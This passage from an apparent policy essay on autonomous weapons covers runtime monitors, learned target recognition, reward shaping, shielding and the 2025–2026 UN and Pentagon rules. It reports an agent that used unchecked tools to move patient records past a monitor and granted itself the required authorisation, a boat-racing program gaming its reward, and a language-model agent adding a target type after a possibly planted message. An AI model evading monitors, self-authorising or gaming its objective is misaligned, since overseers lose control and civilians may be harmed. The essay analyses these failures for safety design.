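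A weapon's monitor could use the same method, but the copy is less useful there. The copy in the evacuation example contains everything the rules refer to, such as cargo lists and permissions, while a copy of the plateau contains only the people the sensors have detected. Repeated simulations of the strike on the water truck would not reveal that the driver is a civilian.

### Ways round the monitor

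A monitor cannot reliably enforce a rule if the system can reach the prohibited result by a route the monitor doesn't check. Kekatos and colleagues found this problem in their own software. Their rule against moving a patient's record to an unauthorised computer covered some of the agent's tools, but three unchecked tools still let the agent copy a record there, write a summary of it there, or create it there after opening the connection. They discovered one of these gaps only because the agent happened to use it during a test run.

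The agent also granted itself the authorisation that the rules required. The researchers fixed this by recording who had issued each authorisation and rejecting any from the agent. They don't claim to have found every gap.

Weapons could have similar gaps. The monitor on the plateau might check every missile launch but not a message that passes a target's coordinates to a second aircraft, which then fires. It might also reset its count of engagements when the computer restarts. The check is safest at the last point every attack has to pass through, such as the circuit that ignites the missile's motor, so the second aircraft would need its own monitor.

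Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose putting such checks in a dedicated chip. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) is a general scheme for tying AI systems to the people legally responsible for them, and one chapter covers defence. For chosen types of attack, the weapon could fire only after, for example, a commander and a legal officer had each separately approved the attack through an independently run component. Someone who broke into one component could not then authorise an attack alone.

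This proposal is sensible and resembles the two locks on a fuze, but AULA has no published results. Its developers have begun simulations that compare the harm AI agents do with and without it. They have not yet written a formal specification or a description of the attacks it must withstand, and they leave its use on lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. Getting two approvals during a mission also requires a radio link. If both officers approve beforehand instead, neither has seen the target.

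### Turning orders into rules

Someone has to translate the commander's orders into rules that a monitor can apply. Under AULA, a planner would write the mission plan in the usual format and attach a machine-readable rule to each relevant paragraph. Each rule would state a condition, what the rule permits or forbids, and whom to notify. When an officer approves the plan, the system records that officer as the person who set the limits. The weapon then carries the rules on board, and its authority remains limited to the set area, period and target types even if it has lost contact. Blycha and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains.

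The record of who approved what wouldn't improve a bad rule, but it could help an inquiry after an accident establish which version of the rules was in force.

De Sanctis and colleagues have tested a way of writing and enforcing rules with exceptions, called SLEEC@run.time. SLEEC stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Their example is a robot that helps diabetic patients with exercise and diet. Under one of its nine rules, if a patient asks for food outside mealtimes, the robot explains why they must wait. If the patient's blood sugar is low, it instead gives them an approved snack and informs a nurse. Four academic experts reviewed the rules, and software then ran them as an executable model.

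In 750 test cases with random conditions, the enforcer chose the expected action every time. The average delay was 76 milliseconds and the longest was 104. A munition diving at 50 metres per second would travel about four metres in the average delay and five in the longest, far less than the 150 metres it needs to turn away. However, the time to evaluate the rules rose roughly with the square of the number of clauses, so longer rulebooks cause longer delays.

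The perfect score shows that the software follows the rules as written. The researchers fed in the conditions directly, so they did not test whether the robot could detect that a patient was tired or distressed. They also worked out the expected actions from the same rules, so the test could not reveal a badly written rule.

In this format, a later exception applies only if the earlier ones also apply, so putting exceptions in the wrong order could make a weapon attack when it should not. Suppose a planner writes, "If the target is a launcher, attack it, unless a clinic is nearby, in which case wait, unless the crew is surrendering, in which case cancel the attack." If the crew surrenders with no clinic nearby, the software never checks for surrender, and the weapon attacks.

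This nesting is deliberate and makes the robot try encouragement before it calls a nurse. For weapons, it is safer to write each prohibition as a separate rule that can stop the attack on its own, as in Arkin's governor. Reviewers should also write the test cases from the commander's intentions, without looking at the code.

### The combat drone flights of February 2026

The clearest public claim that combat aircraft already fly with runtime assurance is about Hivemind, one of the two software packages that Anduril's YFQ-44A combat jet switched between in February 2026. According to Mako's Lieber Institute article, independent monitors continuously keep Hivemind within predefined limits, even when systems degrade or unexpected threats appear, and produce logs that lawyers can inspect. Mako calls the framework "aligned with" F3269-21.

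These are developers' claims, and "aligned with" is weaker than an independent finding that the software complies. Mako gives no figures for how often a monitor intervened or how quickly it acted, and he does not say whether one ever failed to act. He also does not report that the aircraft fired anything.

The switch in flight did not test runtime assurance, because control passed from one complex software package to another rather than to a simple fallback. A runtime assurance test would have to make the complex software do something dangerous and check whether a simple fallback took over early enough. The same month, a General Atomics YFQ-42A flew for four hours with a third package, Collins Aerospace's Sidekick, which carried out commands from a human operator. That flight is evidence that the package can fly the aircraft, but it did not test runtime assurance either.

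The developers could support the claim by publishing how many dangerous commands they injected, how many the monitors caught and how close the aircraft came to each limit. Even excellent figures would mostly concern flight, since F3269-21 deals with limits such as height and distance from other aircraft. Those limits would not have saved the driver of the water truck.

### What software can and cannot check

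Engineers can encode a rule well if it refers to things the weapon can measure or count. An area limit requires a geometric calculation, a deadline requires a clock, and a cap on engagements requires a counter. A no-strike list requires only coordinates, as long as somebody keeps it up to date. The monitor can also check that an authorisation came from the commander by verifying its digital signature. Two competent engineers would usually agree on whether the weapon had obeyed these rules.

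Proportionality is much harder, because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. Software can try to estimate the harm from the size of the warhead and the number of people nearby. But the advantage depends on how many other launchers the enemy has and what the commander plans to do that afternoon, and the aircraft's sensors cannot detect either.

Arkin's solution was for people to set a maximum acceptable harm for each class of target. This is useful, but the software only applies a judgement that people made earlier. Suppose the commander accepts up to two civilian deaths for a launcher because it is shelling a city. If the city's defenders then destroy the enemy's ammunition store, the launcher can no longer fire. Two civilian deaths would now probably be excessive, but the limit in the software would still be two.

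Surrender is difficult for software to recognise. Additional Protocol I protects a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, if he abstains from hostile acts and doesn't try to escape. A soldier can raise his hands or wave a white cloth, and software might learn to recognise both. But there is no generally agreed signal by which the crew of a launcher can surrender to an aircraft, which they may not even have noticed. If they climb out and walk away, they might be surrendering or going to fetch another missile. The enemy may also imitate whatever signal the software accepts, although the law treats a false surrender as a serious breach.

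The law's rule on doubt seems easier to encode, but the minimum recognition score an engineer might use would not fully capture it. In case of doubt, attackers must treat a person as a civilian, and must presume that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or school, is not being used to support military action. The law gives no numerical threshold for doubt, and a score of 94 for a launcher doesn't mean that the object is a launcher 94% of the time unless somebody has checked this in similar conditions. The score also measures resemblance to the target profile, so a system can correctly recognize a bus while there is real doubt about whether it is carrying troops.

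A monitor can at least mark its uncertain judgements as uncertain. The one Kekatos and colleagues built has four possible results: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated and violated. The two middle results mean the judgement rests on a fallible method, such as searching text for suspicious words. Under the default setting, the monitor refers a presumed violation to a human operator, and under the strict setting, it blocks the action. A weapon without a radio link would have to use the strict setting. This helps when the software reports some uncertainty, but the software that mislabelled the water truck reported almost none.

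Developers of these systems are fairly open about what the systems can't do. Kekatos and colleagues write that their monitor can refuse to send ammunition under a medical marking, but can't establish whether anyone intended the deception that would make the shipment perfidy, a war crime. Blycha and colleagues say that judgements of distinction and proportionality remain with the commander and the legal officer, and that software that interprets language may inform those judgements but does not make them.

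### Is partial enforcement worth having?

One reply to these difficulties is that a monitor needn't reproduce the law exactly. IHL forbids many attacks but rarely requires anyone to carry one out, so a rule can be stricter than the law and still be lawful. If engineers cannot encode proportionality, they can forbid any attack when the sensors detect anyone within 150 metres of the target who isn't part of it. That would rule out some lawful strikes, but as long as its sensors worked, the weapon would no longer need to weigh lives against military advantage.

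This is a strong reply, because it replaces a question of moral judgement with one of detection, which engineers can test. But the strict rule will make the weapon less useful, and an enemy who learns the rule can protect every launcher by keeping civilians beside it, which would be unlawful and would endanger those civilians. A commander whose aircraft does not fire might also turn to artillery, which could kill more people, so the rule is better for civilians only if the commander's alternative harms them no more than the aircraft's attack would have.

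The other defence of partial enforcement is that it prevents some errors, if not all. Suppose that, without a monitor, 1,000 missions would produce 50 unintended engagements. Twenty would be outside the attack area, five after the deadline and ten too close to a building on the no-strike list. In the other 15, the aircraft would attack a misidentified vehicle at a permitted time and place. A monitor that enforces only area, time and the no-strike list would prevent 35 of the 50, and it wouldn't need to identify vehicles to do so.

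A monitor that prevented 70% of such attacks would be worth using even though it missed the rest. But the total would fall by 70% only if commanders kept using the weapon in the same way. If the monitor makes them confident enough to fly 4,000 missions instead of 1,000, the expected number of unintended engagements rises to 60, more than before they fitted it. All 60 would pass every check, like the attack on the water truck.

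## Weapons whose behaviour is learned

The recognition software that mistook a water truck for a launcher had learned from thousands of labelled images, rather than following a description written by an engineer. A training program adjusted millions of numbers, called parameters, until most of the software's answers matched the labels. Software made this way can recognise vehicles that nobody could describe in rules. But engineers can't tell from the parameters how it will label a new image, and another round of training can change its behaviour overnight.

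### What an old test is still worth

Suppose the aircraft's recognition software has completed 300 trials without a mistaken attack. The 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is then about 1%. How much a commander can rely on that figure a month later depends on what has changed since the trials.

A frozen model keeps the parameters that testers approved, and a checksum can confirm this. The 1% bound still holds for conditions like those in the trials. But the enemy may have since repainted its launchers or moved them into woods, so a frozen model can still become unsafe.

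Engineers may instead retrain the model between missions, using images from recent flights. The 300 trials then apply to software that is no longer on the aircraft. Suppose the old version labels 950 of 1,000 recorded images correctly and the new version 970. The new version may have corrected 35 errors and introduced 15. If all 15 are ambulances that it now labels as launchers, the weapon has become more accurate but more dangerous. Engineers can still reuse the recorded images by running both versions on them and looking closely at the 50 that only one version labels correctly. Tests of the geofence, the clock and the engagement counter also remain valid if nobody has altered those parts, but the army needs new field trials for the recognition software.

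With online learning, the parameters change during the mission, so by the second hour the aircraft may be running a version that nobody has tested. Earlier trials show how the weapon behaved at the start and, at most, how well the learning procedure worked in the trial conditions. In the field, nobody supplies correct labels. If the aircraft treats its own labels as correct, then after mistaking a water truck for a target and destroying it, it will count the attack as a success and become more confident about the next truck. An enemy could also use decoys to train it to make mistakes.

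A language-model agent plans its actions with a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. Its behaviour can change during a mission even if its parameters stay fixed, because its behaviour also depends on its context. That context includes its orders, incoming messages, notes from earlier steps and the results of any software tools it uses. If each of ten messages may or may not arrive, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and the order of arrival can matter too.

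Mirto and colleagues explain why ordinary software tests are less informative about such agents. The same starting point can lead to different sequences of actions, so passing a test once does not show that the agent will pass it again. Goals such as "escalate appropriately" depend on the situation and have no single correct output to test against. A test result is therefore evidence only of how the agent behaves in similar contexts. Testers should treat the agent's instructions, tools and stored memory as parts of the weapon, so changing any of them changes the weapon, even if the model's checksum stays the same.

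### When the battlefield differs from the training data

Training images come from particular places, seasons and cameras. The launchers in them may be clean and undamaged on a summer training ground, while those on the plateau are muddy, half covered by nets and partly hidden by smoke. Some vehicles on the plateau may belong to no category in the training data. Because test images from the same training ground share the peculiarities of the images the model learned from, it can score very well on them and still do badly on the plateau.

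*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says that performance degrades "unpredictably and without warning" outside the training data. It also points out that armed forces most want autonomy where communications fail and no person can correct the model's mistakes. The second point is strong and applies directly to the six-hour search without a link. "Without warning" goes a little too far, because engineers can build in some warning, though an unreliable one.

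Better tests would reveal some of these weaknesses before use. The ICRC wants states to test autonomous weapons in "realistic and variable operational environments". According to a United Nations transcript, the expert group's chair said in September 2026 that delegations had changed the draft to limit tests to simulations, so that battlefields would not become testing grounds. He thought it was still unclear what counted as a realistic simulation. A separate UN transcript records that another delegation asked the group to restore the word "realistic". That concern about battlefields is reasonable, but an army can fly trials over its own ranges in snow, rain and smoke, with unfamiliar civilian vehicles. Simulations are a poor substitute for such trials when a component is learned.

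### Confidence scores and unfamiliar inputs

The score that comes with a label is a poor warning that something is unfamiliar. A typical recognition network first calculates a raw score for each of its labels, then converts the raw scores into shares that add up to 100%:

share of a label = e^(its raw score) ÷ the sum of e^(raw score) for all labels

Suppose the labels are launcher, fuel tanker and bus, and an image gets raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. The launcher's share is 54.6 ÷ 58.3, or about 94%. Now suppose the image shows a combine harvester, which resembles none of the three, and the raw scores are −6, −9 and −10. The launcher's share is again about 94%, because the calculation uses only the differences between the raw scores and has no option for "none of these".

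Engineers can add an out-of-distribution detector, which flags unfamiliar inputs. One simple kind compares the sum in the formula's denominator with a threshold. The sum is about 58 for the first image and less than 0.003 for the harvester, so a threshold of 1 would accept the first and reject the second. Other detectors measure how far the network's internal representation of an image is from its representations of the training images.

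Real images rarely separate so neatly. Researchers commonly set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, then count how many unfamiliar ones it wrongly accepts. In widely used tests with everyday photographs, SCALE, one of the better methods published in 2024, wrongly accepted about 17% of images that were very different from the training data and about 60% of those that were similar to it. At those rates, the detector on the plateau would reject five in every hundred familiar launchers and accept about sixty in every hundred unfamiliar vehicles that looked similar to those in the training data. The test photographs show things like animals and household objects, so the figures are not estimates for a military sensor. But they suggest that a detector will do worst with vehicles like the water truck, which are unfamiliar but look a lot like a target.

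In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that this weakness is fundamental to detectors that rely on an ordinary classifier. A network that learns to tell launchers from buses needs only the features that separate those two. If it relies on a long tube above the cab, it may be unable to distinguish a crane lorry with its boom lowered from a normal launcher. They argue that larger models and more training data do not remove the problem, because the network still learns to choose the label that fits best rather than to judge whether any label fits.

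A weapon should hold fire when its detector rejects an image as unfamiliar, but the commander should not treat acceptance as proof that the image is familiar. The detector also gives the enemy a reason to make its launchers look strange, since the weapon will not fire at a launcher that the detector rejects.

### Goals that a controller meets in the wrong way

Engineers can also use learning to decide how the aircraft moves. In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives points for the results, and gradually favours the actions that earn the most. The points stand in for what the designers want, but a controller can sometimes score well without doing what they want. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same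 few targets repeatedly. It never finished the race, but on average scored about 20% more than human players.

Similarly, a weapon's controller that earned points whenever the recognition software reported a destroyed launcher could learn to approach lorries from the angle at which they look most like launchers.

Penalties do not reliably prevent bad behaviour. Suppose the drone in the valley must stay north of the river, and its controller gains 10 points for each tank and loses 50 for crossing the river. Searching close to the river finds 0.3 more tanks per mission, which adds 3 points, but carries a 4% chance of crossing, which subtracts 2 points on average. The controller will therefore learn to search there. With a penalty of 500 points it would probably stay away, perhaps so far away that it missed most of the tanks. In either case, it would have to cross the river during training to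 learn that crossing loses points.

### How a shield works

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way to enforce a limit without relying on penalties. A component called a shield removes any action that could lead to a breach of the limit, and the controller chooses freely among the rest.

To build one for the drone, engineers could divide the valley into strips parallel to the river. The river is strip 0, the bank is strip 1, and the numbers rise towards the north. At each step the drone can move one strip north, stay, or move one strip south, and the wind may then push it one strip further south. The possible results near the river are:

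| Strip now | Move north | Stay | Move south | Shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 | 0 or 1 | −1 or 0 | North |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 or 1 | North, stay |
| 3 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | All three |

Engineers calculate the last column by working backwards from the river. They first remove every action that could take the drone into strip 0 or beyond. If some strip then had no actions left, they would treat that strip as forbidden too, and repeat the process until nothing changed. Here every strip keeps at least one action, so a drone that starts north of the river can always stay there. The condition is the same as for the switch in runtime assurance, but the shield already operates while the controller is learning.

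During training, the controller can therefore explore without ever crossing the river, which matters if some of the training takes place in a real aircraft. The shield has to stay on when the weapon is in use, because a controller that has never crossed the river has had no chance to learn that crossing is bad and may often try to cross. Designers can reduce this dependence on the shield by deducting points each time it removes the action the controller would have chosen.

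The guarantee is a mathematical proof about a model of the valley, and it holds in the real valley only as far as the model is accurate. If a gust pushes the drone two strips, it can cross the river from strip 1 even while flying north. Engineers could include such gusts in the model, but if they could occur at every step, working backwards would eliminate every strip, because the drone would be too weak to hold its position. The analysis would then show prospective buyers that no shield could keep the drone north of the river.

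The proof also assumes that the drone's sensors place it in the right strip. If the position estimate can be wrong by one strip, a drone that appears to be in strip 3 might be in strip 2, where moving south is dangerous. The shield must then allow only actions that are safe from every strip the drone might be in, so it can let the drone move south only when the drone appears to be in strip 4 or beyond. As with a geofence, a spoofed satellite signal could defeat the shield.

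Detailed models quickly become too large. A model with 100 by 100 squares, ten heights, eight headings, five speeds and twenty fuel levels has 80 million states, which a computer can handle. Adding ten vehicles that could each be in any square multiplies this by 10⁴⁰. Designers therefore have to simplify, and will usually do so by leaving out much of how civilians move. A shield meant to prevent attacks on civilian vehicles would also depend on the recognition software to identify them.

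### The X-62A flights

The best-known flights of learned controllers in a combat aircraft were in the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified to be flown by experimental software. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the programme. In December 2022 controllers trained by machine learning flew the aircraft over Edwards Air Force Base in California. In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other, and neither fired a weapon. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the software off, but DARPA reported that they never needed to during the dogfights.

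The team made 21 test flights in this period and updated the learned controllers between them, changing more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, or about 5,000 per flight. Even if the software had stayed the same and all 21 flights had been free of dangerous behaviour, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such behaviour would have been about 13% per flight. Because the software kept changing, the flights are much weaker evidence about the safety of any single version. They are better evidence that engineers can revise learned flight software quickly when a pilot is there to take over.

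The US Air Force then began to modify more F-16s for such tests, under a project called VENOM. In May and June 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab let Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing, fly a Gripen E fighter in exercises against distant opponents. The agent manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled when to fire, but the pilot made the decision. The uncrewed jets that flew with Hivemind and Sidekick in February 2026 cannot carry a safety pilot, so their developers have to rely on automatic monitors and remote operators.

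### What counts as a significant change?

Under the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, states should ensure that a weapon system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning" (paragraph III.7C). They should also review any modification that has a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects (paragraph IV.2).

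Mission parameters are the commander's limits, not the numbers inside a model, so retraining a classifier can change which vehicles the weapon attacks as "launchers" without changing any mission parameter. Paragraph III.7C also covers only changes that the system makes itself, so only IV.2 applies when engineers retrain the classifier between missions.

Whether an update is "significant", and so needs a review, can depend on where the weapon is used. Suppose the old classifier flags 95% of launchers and wrongly flags 2% of other vehicles, and the retrained one flags 97% and 3%. The plateau has two launchers and 198 other vehicles, so the expected number of false alarms rises from about four to about six, while the number of launchers found hardly changes. The chance that an alert is right falls from 32% to 25%. Judged by its effects in this mission, the update is significant and needs a review,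 even though each rate changed by only one or two percentage points. In an area with few other vehicles, the same update might be harmless.

Only testing can show whether an update needs a full review, so a state needs a screening test for every update, however small. The test should compare the new version with the last version that reviewers approved. If each update raises the false-alarm rate by a tenth of its previous value, no single step looks significant, but after seven updates the rate has almost doubled, from 2% to 3.9%.

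The language-model agent is a harder case for the draft. Suppose a commander orders one to attack missile launchers on the plateau before noon. During the mission it receives a message that the enemy is hiding missiles in water trucks, and it decides that water trucks now count as launchers. The message may be true, mistaken or planted by the enemy. Neither the model's parameters nor the wording of the order has changed, so a government could claim that the agent merely interpreted the order.

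That would be a poor reading of III.7C. The permitted target types are mission parameters, and the agent has added one. The word "including" also makes machine learning only one example of how a system might do this. If the agent had instead concluded that launchers usually park under trees and searched the woods first, it would have changed its route but none of the commander's limits. The rule would be clearer if, instead of using the word "significantly", it barred the system from changing anything the commander had to set before launch.

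Engineers could try to enforce such a rule by storing the target types in a list that the agent cannot edit. But the agent could still label a water truck as a launcher when it requests an attack, so the label would have to come from a separate recognition system that does not read the agent's messages.

Some states and campaigners have objected to the qualifier "significantly". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that participants in a January 2026 consultation were concerned about the word, and that a few wanted updates to AI systems to lead to new training and technical support. This is a sensible demand, since an operator who has learned one version's typical mistakes may not notice that the next version makes different ones. In *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'*, the advocacy group Article 36 had already listed preventing changes without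 meaningful human control as one of the core elements of an earlier draft.

The text changed again after December. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists another version from June and the final report from September. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes the summer draft as assuring that only a human can change the system's target and mission parameters, which sounds stricter than III.7C. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said hours before the group adopted its report that it did not read the text as excluding autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a person has already authorised. Türkiye's reading fits the distinction between searching the woods first and adding a new type of target.

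States also disagreed about the review of modifications. Pakistan's delegate told the United Nations meeting that such reviews matter more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon. Russia wanted to delete what seems to have been the same provision, because it thought legal review already covered modifications. Russia's argument would hold if everyone agreed on when a modified weapon counts as new. They may not agree when the software is learned, since the aircraft, the missile and even the program code can stay the same while the parameters change.

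Türkiye also said that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. A state that buys its weapons abroad may therefore receive an update without learning what changed, and would have to find out through its own tests.

### Should weapons learn in the field?

The case for banning online learning is strongest for target recognition. Testers measure a weapon's behaviour before a commander approves it, but online learning then changes that behaviour in ways nobody has measured. Pakistan argued that people can judge an attack by its anticipated effects only if they can anticipate how the system will behave. With online learning, they would also have to anticipate what data the system will encounter and what it will learn from them. The weapon would in effect be tested on the battlefield, which the chair wanted to avoid.

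The military counterargument is that a weapon that cannot change soon becomes useless. In the war in Ukraine, both sides often alter their jamming, decoys and camouflage within weeks. If the enemy covers its launchers with a new kind of net, a classifier that used to find 95% of them might find half. If a ship's defensive gun fails to recognise a new missile, the crew could be killed.

This is a good argument for fast updates, but a much weaker one for learning during a mission. When the aircraft lands, people can label its new images, retrain the classifier, run it on the recorded test images and install it the next morning. Learning during the mission would save perhaps a day. The overnight update is still risky, because the army might have time for only 30 field trials, far too few to show that mistakes are rare.

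Engineers can reduce that risk by limiting an urgent change to one that only prevents attacks. If the army finds that its classifier mistakes water trucks for launchers, engineers could train a separate filter to recognise water trucks instead of retraining the classifier. The aircraft could then attack only if the approved classifier labels the vehicle a launcher and the filter does not reject it. A bad filter will make the aircraft miss some launchers, but any vehicle it attacks will still be one that the approved classifier labels a launcher. The filter could add to the danger only by saving a missile that the aircraft later uses on another vehicle by mistake, which a cap on engagements would not prevent. Such an update could reasonably go into use after a short check.

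A filter cannot help the aircraft find launchers under new nets, because the aircraft would have to attack things it previously ignored. That requires retraining, which a procedure used by medical regulators might speed up. Mirto and colleagues mention the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on predetermined change control plans, in which the maker of an AI-enabled medical device describes in advance the changes it intends to make and how it will test each one. If the regulator accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. A weapons reviewer could likewise approve retraining on new camouflage in advance, provided false alarms for every type of civilian vehicle stay below a stated limit. The comparison is imperfect because a hospital can usually find out when a device has harmed a patient, while an army may never learn whom its aircraft struck.

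A ban on online learning would be most limiting for a weapon that operates for weeks without a communications link, such as an uncrewed submarine, because nobody could update it during that time. But such a weapon also has the longest time to learn something wrong, and nobody would be able to notice. Having it stop attacking when too much of what it detects is unfamiliar would be safer than letting it learn online. Letting an aircraft learn to fly with a damaged wing is easier to justify, because engineers can confine that learning to the flight controls and have a monitor enforce the aircraft's limits.

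A ban only on changing parameters would not cover the language-model agent. The agent could draw a false conclusion from its record of an earlier strike and choose its next target differently, even though its parameters had not changed. To cover the agent, the ban would have to apply to any change during a mission in what the weapon treats as a target, whether the change comes from new parameters, a stored note or a message.

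## Should design limits be binding law?

A geofence, a deadline or a ban on online learning protects civilians only if an army adopts it and keeps it when it becomes inconvenient. The most detailed requirements of this kind are in national policies, which governments can change or waive. IHL binds states much more firmly, but no treaty sets limits on area, time and learning for autonomous weapons in general.

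### The Pentagon's directive

US Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive aimed "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. The causes it listed included human error, coding errors, poor communications and enemy cyber attacks.

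The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, still requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement. Engineers must verify the hardware and software, test the weapon in realistic conditions, and repeat tests after changes to confirm that its safety features still work. Operators need a display they can understand and clear procedures for switching the weapon on and off.

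According to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*, senior officials must also review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it is exempt. One exemption covers supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and occupied bases against sudden attacks, so Phalanx would need no senior review. The aircraft over the plateau would need both reviews.

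The directive bans nothing outright. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for the revision and later co-wrote the experiments on automation bias, told reporters that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon. He called the revision "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

The directive has the force of an order inside the department. But the department can rewrite it, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent, and a foreign civilian injured by the weapon can't sue under it. Congress could make the policy harder to bypass. A legislative provision summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory would require the secretary to notify the defence committees of any waiver within 30 days and explain the reasons. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons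 Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate committee had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but committee approval alone does not make them law.

### An overdue update and an unpublished doctrine

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. It gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defence secretary, 90 days (until 3 September) to update the directive and required him to review it every year. No updated text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is still the latest that outsiders can read. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the update without publishing it.

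The White House memorandum gives some idea of what the update should contain. It calls for faster adoption of AI and for AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed". Nobody could do this during the six-hour search, because the aircraft would have no radio link. Correcting the aircraft after it lands would be too late for anyone it had attacked by mistake.

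Some analysts want the update to cover more than the aircraft and the missile. CSIS argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. This would close a gap, because such software can determine which vehicles people attack even if it never launches a missile.

The Pentagon had already changed its doctrine on how US forces choose targets, approving the new version in April 2026 without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg report. The doctrine describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI may require US forces to adopt completely autonomous systems. It also warns of serious moral and legal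 dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This statement and the doctrine can both be true, since the official was describing current practice and the doctrine is about the future. The doctrine is therefore better evidence of what American planners expect than of what any weapon does now. Completely autonomous systems would not necessarily breach Directive 3000.09, which allows autonomous weapons that pass its tests and reviews.

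### Can a supplier set the limits?

A company may also try to restrict how an army uses its products. The AI developer Anthropic wanted assurances in its contract that the US military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a republished Associated Press report. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the company must allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful, and he sought to label it a supply chain risk. Trump tried to stop federal agencies from using its chatbot, Claude, and Anthropic sued. NSPM-11 later required agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company could block, degrade or materially modify an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also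 end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but can grant exceptions of up to a year. Fudan University cites an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that links the clause to the Anthropic dispute. The case for the government is that elected leaders and their commanders answer for the use of force, and that troops can't rely on a tool its supplier might withdraw during a battle. The case for the supplier is that a developer may know better than its customer where a model fails, and that "any lawful use" is a loose limit while governments disagree about what the law requires. A restriction that both sides accept before delivery would largely remove the danger of a sudden withdrawal, but it would not answer the objection that a private company should not decide which lawful weapons a state may have.

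### What the Red Cross recommends

The ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits two kinds of autonomous weapons and restricts all others. It has recommended this structure since 2021 and repeated the recommendation in November 2026, as Anews reported.

One prohibition proposed by the ICRC would cover unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A weapon that learned new target types during a mission would be an obvious candidate. The other would cover weapons that directly target people. The ICRC's reasons for it include human dignity and the difficulty of recognising that a soldier has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight.

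The remaining weapons could attack only objects that are military objectives by nature, within limits on area, duration and scale, and in places without civilians. A person would also have to supervise them and be able to intervene. Phalanx could meet these conditions on the open sea. The search of the plateau would not meet them, however well its geofence worked, because there are villages in the area and no link to a supervisor.

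Under the ICRC's proposal, design limits are conditions for using the weapons that remain legal, and they don't legalize a weapon with a prohibited purpose. A drone that targeted individual soldiers would be illegal even with a perfect geofence and a 15-minute timer.

The ICRC's ban on targeting people would not stop the aircraft from attacking a missile launcher, even though the attack would probably kill the crew. This makes the ban look rather arbitrary as a protection for human dignity. It's easier to defend on legal grounds, because a launcher is a military objective whatever its crew are doing, whereas the law protects a soldier from the moment he surrenders.

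### From the December draft to the September report

The prohibitions in the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS mostly restated existing law. The measures that come closest to design limits, in paragraphs III.7A to E, were ones that states "should" ensure, so an army that left a timer out of a weapon would probably not have broken the draft even if states had made it a treaty word for word. Paragraph III.8 was firmer, because it said that designers and developers, as well as users, "must" take the measures into account.

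The December draft lacked references to predictability, explainability and traceability, but they were back in the text by the final session, which began on 31 August 2026. One delegation welcomed them as a foundation for human control, according to a United Nations transcript.

The group was due to finish on Friday 4 September. That evening the chair stopped the clock, a diplomatic device that lets a meeting continue past its deadline, and delegates adopted the report early on Saturday. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. The final version no longer mentioned design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

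Participants' statements give partial evidence of what happened to the five paragraphs:

| December 2025 draft | Latest evidence from participants |
|---|---|
| III.7A: chain of command, human legal assessment, ethics | Chain of command and human assessment in the draft on 1 September; ethics later removed |
| III.7B: limits on targets, duration, area and engagements | In the draft on 1 September |
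| III.7C: limits on the system changing its mission parameters | A paragraph on mission parameters remained hours before adoption |
| III.7D: deactivation or self-destruction | Deactivation or neutralisation in the draft on 1 September |
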